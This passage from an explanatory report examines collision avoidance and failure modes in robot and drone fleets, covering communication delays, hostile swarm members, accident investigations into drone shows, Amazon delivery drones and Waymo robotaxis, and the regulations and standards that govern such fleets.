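The simplest defence against delay is to drive more slowly. *Learning Multi-Agent Local Collision-Avoidance for Collaborative Carrying tasks with Coupled Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) gives the calculation for two real four-legged robots that carry a load together. A learned policy on a separate computer directs both. Sending the sensor data takes 25 ms on average, the policy's cycle adds 50 ms, and sending the commands back takes another 25 ms. With a safety distance of 10 cm, the maximum speed is

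v = d/t = 0.10 m / 0.10 s = 1 m/s.

The researchers lowered the speed limit by a fifth, to 0.8 m/s, to allow for longer delays of up to 125 ms. However, the formula counts only the distance a robot travels before a new command arrives. A robot that needs another 5 cm to stop would have to stay below 0.5 m/s.

Engineers can also include the delay in training. *CALF* (2026), a paper on learning over unreliable networks, reports that studies consistently find that delay severely harms learned policies that weren't trained with it. If the delay is always the same number of steps, adding the most recent actions to the policy's input is enough in theory to handle it. But with five possible actions and a delay of four steps, this multiplies the number of possible inputs by 5⁴ = 625. Varying delays and lost messages are harder to handle.

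In *LEARN* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), less frequent messages did no measurable harm. In simulation, eight drones swapped sides through a field of obstacles while receiving updates on their neighbours' positions and speeds. Every drone ran the same policy, trained by reinforcement learning. A barrier filter shaped the reward during training but did not run in flight.

| Updates per second | Drones that reached their goals without a collision | Drones that hit another drone | Runs in which every drone succeeded |
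|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86.4% | 8.9% | 51.0% |
| 25 | 87.7% | 6.6% | 53.0% |
| 5 | 88.5% | 6.1% | 48.9% |

The small differences are probably due to chance, since each row comes from about 50 runs. The drones flew at roughly 0.5 m/s, so they moved only about 10 cm between updates even at the lowest rate. Chiu and colleagues warn that a sudden change of speed, for example after a drone hits an obstacle, could make infrequent updates much more dangerous. They flew the policy on six real drones that used only onboard sensing and computing, but they tested reduced update rates only in simulation.

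In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026) combined MARL with a filter that can work when some messages are lost. They divided teams of 40 to 100 simulated robots into four groups. Robots within a group always had each other's positions, but 20% of the messages between groups were lost, and a neural network estimated the missing positions. The filter blocked any move into a floor cell that a robot from a neighbouring group could reach in the next step, and made the whole group wait if it found no safe combination of moves.

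No collisions occurred in 100 episodes at each team size, but the true rate could still be as high as 3% of episodes. The filter changed 3.5% to 7.9% of the robots' moves. It is unclear how many of these corrections the lost messages caused, because there are no figures for the same teams without message loss.

The filter's proof holds only if the robots' positions are correct. Suppose the filter estimates that another group's robot is in cell 10 of an aisle. From there, the robot could reach cells 9 to 11 in one step, so the filter keeps its own robots out of those three cells. If the robot is actually in cell 12, the filter may send one of its own robots into cell 12 or 13 and cause a collision. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that when messages are lost, safety depends on how accurate the estimates are.

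### Unreliable radio outdoors

Real-world tests of these problems are rare. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reviewed 330 papers on robot swarms and found that only 8% included outdoor experiments and only 1% tested more than three drones outdoors.

One collision-avoidance system for drone swarms uses no reward-based learning. Each drone calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, then broadcasts it. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it takes avoiding action. The system's developers carried out 140 individual drone flights outdoors, including six group flights with eight drones, and report that the swarm avoided all collisions despite wind, GPS errors and lost messages. Each safety check took about half a second, including 300 to 500 ms for broadcasting,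 so a drone flying at 5 m/s would travel about 2.5 m during a check.

Looking four seconds ahead gives some protection against lost messages. If a drone sent a new box every second, four boxes would cover any given moment. If 20% of messages were lost independently, the chance of losing all four would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But radio interference lasting several seconds could block all four, so repeating messages helps mainly when losses are independent.

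The drawback is that drones make unnecessary avoidance manoeuvres, because a drone rarely uses all the space in its box. Calculating the boxes more carefully can reduce this problem. In one comparison, Phillips and colleagues limited the calculation to 1 ms and got two overlapping boxes, which would have triggered a false alarm. When they allowed 50 ms, the boxes for the same two drones no longer overlapped.

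In *SwarmNxt* (2026), six real drones controlled by a conventional planner repeatedly crossed a small circle for about two hours of total flight time without a collision. To avoid collisions, the researchers set a safety radius of 0.45 m, which covered the largest error they had observed in how the drones followed their planned paths. Only 0.2% of messages were lost, so the flights provide little evidence of how the drones would perform with a radio link that often fails.

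### Drifting without satellite positions

If every drone relies on satellite positioning, a single loss of signal affects them all. *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (2025) simulated such a loss by switching three real hovering drones to a fallback at the same moment. The fallback uses only the drones' positions relative to each other and involves no reward-based learning. The drones stayed in formation and did not collide, but the whole group drifted 100 m at up to 7 m/s.

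The fallback therefore kept the drones from hitting each other, which is all that many safety filters for groups check, but it would not have stopped them from drifting into a building or over a crowd. To prevent that, a drone also needs to be able to detect its surroundings or land without satellite positions.

### False data and hostile members

A hostile member can be harder to handle than a broken one because it may appear to work normally. Computer scientists call such a member Byzantine. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) cites studies in which a single compromised teammate severely degraded some of the best cooperative policies.

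False data sent to one robot can make a different robot crash. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) examined two swarm controllers that were written by hand rather than trained by reward. With one, false position data for one drone caused another to hit an obstacle, because the controller prioritized keeping formation over avoiding collisions. With the other, a drone flew into one that was following the misled drone. Investigators who checked only the drones that collided might find nothing wrong with them. Prioritizing collision avoidance should prevent some of these crashes, but it would break the formation.

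If several robots measure the same thing, the group can limit the influence of false reports. Suppose five robots estimate the distance to an object as 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 and 20 m. The average is 8 m, but the median is 5 m and would stay there however large the false value became. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a more general rule of this kind that leads a group to the correct estimate even when hostile robots report arbitrary values.

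This protection requires extra robots. A median can withstand one false report among three and two among five, so a group needs 2*f* + 1 reports to tolerate *f* false ones. The median can also discard a true warning as an outlier, for example when only one of five robots can see a person behind a shelf. A safer design would let any robot's warning slow the others down, but a hostile member could then stop the fleet with false warnings.

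A robot's neighbours often learn its position only from its own messages, so they have no other report to compare them with. The survey lists missing authentication as a weakness of systems that assign tasks to robots. Authentication can show that a message came from a particular robot, but not that its contents are true. A robot can protect itself better by checking its neighbours' reports against its own sensors and stopping if the two disagree.

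Such a fallback is most useful if it shares as little as possible with the main controller. If a policy fails dangerously in 1% of hours and a separate emergency stop fails in 1% of the cases where the robot needs it, both fail in only 0.01% of hours. That calculation no longer holds if both depend on the same laser scanner, because dirt on the lens could disable them at once.

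## Records of working fleets and the rules they operate under

Fleets in daily use fail in ways that nobody thought to test for, and after a serious accident, investigators or the operator often publish an account. These accounts can cover fleets of hundreds of machines working close to ordinary people. But many of the fleets follow programmed routes, and operators seldom disclose whether any part of the software learned from rewards.

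### How working fleets coordinate

Light-show drones use the simplest method. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* describes the system used by 500 drones, made by the Chinese company Damoda, that were involved in an accident in Melbourne in 2023. The operator loads each drone with a list of positions, times and light colours. Each drone follows its own list, flying as little as 1.5 m from its neighbours, and has no sensors to detect them. A receiver on the ground corrects the drones' satellite positions to within centimetres. The method needs no learning, but it prevents collisions only while every drone keeps to its listed positions and times.

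Amazon's delivery drone, the MK30, flies a planned route while a pilot monitors it remotely. It weighs just under 80 pounds (36 kg) empty, according to WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*. In CNN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*, Amazon describes an onboard system that detects obstacles missing from its satellite images, such as clotheslines. Neither article explains how Amazon trained that system.

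Central software assigns work to Amazon's warehouse robots and plans their movements. In July 2025, the company announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and that a model called DeepFleet would make the robots' travel 10% more efficient. A technical paper from Amazon describes models that learn from recordings of warehouse traffic, rather than from rewards, to predict how the robots will move next.

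Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, runs its driving software on board each car, and remote staff can respond when the software requests help. In 2022, Waymo researchers reported that adding reinforcement learning to imitation of human drivers made a simulated car safer in difficult scenes. The car was trained alone, without a team reward, and the result does not show how much of the software now on the road was trained with rewards.

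| Fleet | Main method of coordination | Published role of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Damoda show drones | A timed list of positions for each drone | None |
| Amazon delivery drones | Planned routes, onboard obstacle detection and a monitoring pilot | Not disclosed |
| Amazon warehouse robots | Central software, with a model that predicts traffic | None in the DeepFleet paper |
| Waymo taxis | Driving software in each car, with remote staff for questions | Research on single cars in simulation; use on the road unclear |

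None of these fleets is known to use MARL to keep its machines apart, so their accidents provide little evidence about whether learned coordination is safe. They do show what else can go wrong when many machines share a site, a map or a radio link.

### Eighty-nine drones over Sydney

The NSW Government planned 22 shows of 1,000 drones each over 11 nights for the 2026 Vivid Sydney festival, according to its *Vivid Sydney to light up Cockle Bay*. At 7.30 p.m. on Monday 25 May, soon after the series began, the drones were forming a double helix over the harbour when some drifted out of formation and began to fall. Cove (2026), in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*, reports that 83 crashed into the harbour and six landed on the ground or on structures, including a bridge. Nobody reported an injury.

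According to the operator, SkyMagic, quoted in SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*, an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency" made the drones' positions less accurate, and some began emergency landings. Some drones reached the geofence, the virtual boundary of the show, and shut down their motors as designed. The company said it had not seen the problem in tests, rehearsal or the checks just before take-off. According to a longer version of its statement in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, the pilots ordered the fleet to stop in the air, assessed the situation and then brought the unaffected drones home.

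Both emergency responses give up the drone to protect people, which works only if nobody is underneath. SkyMagic said no drone left the safety boundary, and the festival knew of none that had landed outside the exclusion zone. But a witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* (2026) said a drone fell within metres of people. Both accounts could be true if the zone ended close to where people were standing or if some of them worked inside it. *Drone Shows Look Simple. They Are Not* (Tomlin, 2026) repeats reports that about 100 of the drones carried pyrotechnics, which could have made a landing on a wharf more dangerous.

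The drones almost certainly failed for a shared reason, since independent faults would practically never bring down 89 of 1,000 in one show unless each drone was very unreliable. The shared reason is less certain. SkyMagic later cited outside interference and said that it saw no sign of foul play, though it had not ruled anything out. The company has an interest in an external cause, and its explanation does not show why the other 900 or so drones, which flew in the same area, did not fall.

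The ATSB (2026) investigation page lists the accident under the categories "collision with terrain" and "datalink" (the radio connection to the drones), but these categories are not findings. When the bureau opened the case, it was still collecting video, flight data and interviews and expected to publish its final report in the last quarter of 2026.

Neither SkyMagic's statements nor the investigation page mentions reinforcement learning. Tomlin writes that show drones generally follow programmed paths, but SkyMagic has not published how its software works. The accident is therefore not evidence for or against learned coordination. A learned fleet that relied on the same radio link and satellite positioning could have lost them in the same way.

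The festival replaced its remaining drone shows with fireworks. In a commentary republished by ScienceAlert, Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts of Queensland University of Technology argue that how a system responds to a failure matters more than the failure itself. They want autonomous aircraft to compare landing sites and pick the least risky. That would be a large change for drones like those in Melbourne, whose landing mode takes them straight down.

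### Too much wind in Melbourne

The accident in Melbourne three years earlier destroyed far more of the fleet, and its cause is much clearer. On 14 July 2023, wind pushed the 500 Damoda drones out of position, and 427 of them ended up in the harbour. The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 m/s, or 15.6 knots. Before launch, the crew measured wind of up to 14 knots at ground level. The pilot remarked that they had not checked for gusts at the height of the show, but took no further readings. The wind in the show area was more than twice the limit.

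The ground computer displayed the wind speed that the drones were experiencing, but the pilot did not know this, and the software had no alarm for it. The failure took about two and a half minutes:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot starts the launch sequence |
| 15 seconds after the first take-off | 45 drones show errors |
| Over the next 30 seconds | Another 78 drones are out of position |
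| 18:31:11 | The swarm automatically sets off for the show area |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the drones to hold position, but has not selected any |
| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches every drone still in contact |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |

About a quarter of the fleet had reported errors before the swarm left the launch area. The operator has since added points during the launch where the crew must decide whether to continue.

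The warnings also left very little margin. The computer reported a drone as "too far" from its target only when it was more than 0.8 m away, so two drones 1.5 m apart could each drift 0.75 m towards the other and collide without triggering that warning.

Once the drones were in the air, the pilot had no good way to recover them. The wind was too strong for them to hold position, and ordering the whole swarm to fly home would probably have caused more collisions because the drones could not detect one another. Better coordination, learned or programmed, might have prevented some collisions, but the motors would still have been too weak for the wind.

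The ATSB also found that the pilot had an unusually high workload and was probably under pressure to go ahead with the show. Interruptions included the client asking whether it would take place. None of the ATSB's findings concerns learning.

### An injury in Orlando

On 21 December 2024, a drone from a 500-drone Christmas show in Orlando, Florida, flew into the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* lists several errors in preparing the show. The crew had not sent the drones the file with their final flight paths. The show was also rotated by 7°, which brought the geofence too close to the audience, and the crew had set the fence to 5 m instead of the company's usual 1 m. As the drones moved to their first picture, they changed position and height,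 and some collided.

The NTSB published its final report on 15 September 2026. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the investigators found that the flight area was 59 feet (18 m) out of place. The drone that hit the boy had climbed to about 138 feet (42 m) and hovered before it came down. It reached 66 mph and was still flying at about 45 mph when it hit him. A drone of this type weighs just under a kilogram, so at 45 mph it has about 200 joules of kinetic energy, nearly four times as much as one of the Zurich racing drones at full speed.

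A drone whose motors are shut down at a geofence keeps moving past the boundary as it falls. Without air resistance, a drone takes almost three seconds to fall from 42 m, so if it crosses the fence at 10 m/s, it lands about 29 m beyond it. Britain's air accident investigator reported a case in which a single show drone climbed to 196 m, left its geofence and automatically lost power (AAIB, 2025). It landed in a hedge 50 m beyond the area the operator had kept clear. The operator, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's estimate of its height. The fault affected only that drone, unlike the set-up errors in Orlando, which affected the whole show.

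The Orlando pilot lost control of 43 drones but let the others finish, because he judged that intervening could create more hazards. He later told investigators that another five or ten minutes to repeat his checklist might have prevented the failure. According to the published findings, the causes were in preparation and procedures, not a learned policy. The operator, Sky Elements, accepted the findings and now requires two certified pilots at every show, independent checks of the settings and larger safety zones. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, suspended a pilot's licence for safety violations at the show.

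### Two delivery drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an independent copy of the official record, describes the first collision. Amazon's ground crews normally scan the surroundings from rooftops in the morning and around midday. That day they scanned at about 6:58 a.m. and found no obstruction. Workers put up a mobile crane about 1.25 miles from the delivery centre between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone hit it at 9:49.

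The drone's planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane operator estimated the crane's height at 197.3 feet, so a drone passing over the highest point would have cleared it by about 3 feet. The operator thought both drones hit the crane lower down, at 150 to 165 feet. The first drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet, when it was still 150 feet from the crane, so either it then descended or one of the figures is wrong.

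The crane operator had stopped work and was examining the damage from the first crash when the second drone arrived at about 9:58, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt. Amazon had nine minutes after the first crash to stop or divert other drones in the area. The second collision suggests that the loss of the first drone triggered no such response, or triggered it too late.

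According to FOX Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*, Amazon concluded from its own review that neither the drones nor their supporting technology had a problem, but it introduced more thorough visual inspections for cranes and other moving obstructions. The official record sets out the facts but does not state a cause. An outdated picture of the surroundings clearly contributed, since nobody had scanned the area after the crane went up. The drones' own sensors should have provided a backup, but Amazon has not explained publicly why they did not prevent either collision, so it is impossible to tell whether a learned component failed.

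In a later accident near Detroit, an MK30 took off after a delivery and hit a thin fibre-optic cable. The drone damaged a neighbour's garage but hurt nobody. Only one drone crashed, but any other drone with the same difficulty detecting thin cables could crash the same way.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and some Waymo taxis stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening. The company later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that they could go, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that the answers came late.

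Suppose ten people are on duty and each takes 30 seconds to answer a request from a car. On an ordinary evening, a car waits 30 seconds. If 200 cars send requests at the same moment, the last of them waits ten minutes, often in the middle of a junction. Each car has worked as designed, and a test of one car would not reveal the problem.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation step out of caution and would give its cars more information about power cuts. By this account, the delay came from a procedure people had chosen, and the company did not attribute it to a learned policy.

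Warehouse robots can hit each other even when the public is kept out. In July 2021, three robots collided on the storage grid of the British online grocer Ocado in south-east London and started a fire. Ocado identified the collision as the cause, but its brief public statement did not explain why the robots had collided.

### What incident records leave out

These accidents involved real weather, crowds and commercial pressure. Few fault tests would have included a crane that went up half an hour after the morning inspection or a client asking for an answer during the final checks. Shared causes are also easy to find in the records, because a failure of many machines at once is hard to overlook.

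Fleet records are much less useful for measuring how often accidents happen. Amazon says it delivers nearly 6,000 packages a day by drone, or about 2.2 million a year at that pace, but calculating a crash rate also requires a complete count of crashes. The FAA told WXYZ that operators must report incidents that cause a serious injury or more than $500 of property damage, not counting the drone itself. Under that rule alone, an American operator that lost 89 drones in a harbour would not have to report it if the drones hit nobody and damaged nothing else.

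Investigators also choose which cases to pursue. For example, the NTSB decided not to investigate an Amazon drone incident in Texas that caused only minor damage (FLYING, *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*). Accidents in front of a large crowd are more likely to lead to a public report, which makes drone shows look worse than machines that fail over an empty field or inside a private warehouse.

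Records of working fleets mostly omit near misses. Any drones that flew safely past the Tolleson crane between 8:00 and 9:49 would be useful evidence of how well the obstacle detection worked, but the NTSB's account covers only the flight that ended in a collision. The operator may have the flight data. At a drone show, spectators on the ground wouldn't notice two drones passing 20 cm apart.

The records also lack a comparison group. Suppose a warehouse with learned coordination has ten collisions a year and one with programmed coordination has five. If the first has four times as many robot journeys, its collision rate is half that of the second. Even with equal numbers of journeys, narrower aisles or more people at one site could explain the difference. Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, but these figures measure the complete service,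 including the cars' sensors, the choice of roads and the remote staff, so we can't tell from them what reinforcement learning contributed.

89 drones that fall because of one radio problem count as one event, not 89 independent pieces of evidence. The same applies to the 427 drones in Melbourne. Operators could make such events more informative by publishing the number of flights, the near misses, the software version and whether a learned component was in control.

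### Approval for drones

Most rules were first written for one machine with one person responsible for it. The basic American rules for small drones, Part 107, require the pilot to keep the drone in sight and forbid one person from flying several at once. The FAA can waive both requirements, and the drones in the Orlando show flew under a waiver. Amazon's flights in Arizona operated under Part 135, the rules for small commercial carriers, with an exemption for drones.

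In August 2025, the FAA proposed general rules, known as Part 108, for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Under the proposal, manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted technical standards, and operators would need a permit or a certificate. A delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 drones in active use. Operators would also have to share their planned flights so that routes do not conflict. The proposal therefore covers groups of drones as well as single drones, although a final rule may differ. Sharing routes keeps drones apart, but it would not have revealed the crane in Tolleson.

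The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses machine learning more directly. Its March 2024 guidance covers how developers should define a system's operating conditions, manage training data and test the trained model. It applies to supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without them. EASA left reinforcement learning for later work. The model must also stay fixed after approval. The guidance focuses on individual AI-based systems and includes no specific test for a team of learned policies. In November 2025, EASA made its first proposal for formal specifications based on this work.

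Military swarms also raise the question of which actions a person must approve. The British defence laboratory Dstl reports army experiments in which people command eight drones as a group, but does not specify in its announcement which actions require approval.

### Approval for vehicles and warehouse robots

The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers warehouse robots. If a machine uses machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function, an independent body must assess it. The regulation allows the machine to keep learning after approval, but only within limits that the manufacturer must set in advance. It is less clear whether a policy that stopped learning before delivery counts as self-evolving.

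Whether a learned policy needs this assessment also depends on which component performs the safety function. If the policy chooses a robot's next task and a conventional laser scanner stops the robot when it detects a person, the scanner performs the safety function and the policy may not need the assessment. The regulation treats several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole. A fleet with a single controller might count as one machine, but robots that only share a floor might not.

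ISO 3691-4 is the main international standard for driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse robots. It requires a truck to detect people in its path and stop for them, and sets reliability levels for the parts that do this. It also covers the site, including the space needed to keep a person from being trapped between a truck and a wall. A fleet can still deadlock when each robot meets these requirements. The standard was written for conventional safety controls and gives no procedure for approving a policy that keeps learning.

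Driverless cars fall under several standards. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faulty electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that works correctly but can't identify an unusual object. It also covers a learned policy that takes a risky shortcut because its reward favoured it. UL 4600 requires the developer to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to run without a driver. The standard covers machine learning and requires the developer to update the argument as the software changes and reports come in from the road.

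These standards are largely voluntary in the United States. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety rules, and no federal agency approves the driving software before use. States can add requirements, and California issues separate permits for testing and for commercial service.

| Rule or standard | What it mainly assesses | Learning after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Part 108, as proposed in 2025 | The drone's design, the operator and conflicts between planned flights | No special procedure |
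| EASA guidance of 2024 | One AI-based system | Not covered; the model stays fixed |
| EU Machinery Regulation | One machine, or several that work as a whole | Possible within limits set in advance |
| ISO 3691-4 | A truck, its control system and the site | No special procedure |
| UL 4600 | A driverless vehicle and the services that support it | Changes require an updated safety case |

A fixed policy, like those used on Interstate 24, is easier to approve than one that keeps learning. But a fleet can change even if no machine learns. For example, after an update to half of its robots, the two halves may follow different conventions at the same doorway. Approval for the whole fleet would have to specify which versions may work together, how many machines one supervisor can handle and what the other machines do when one disappears.
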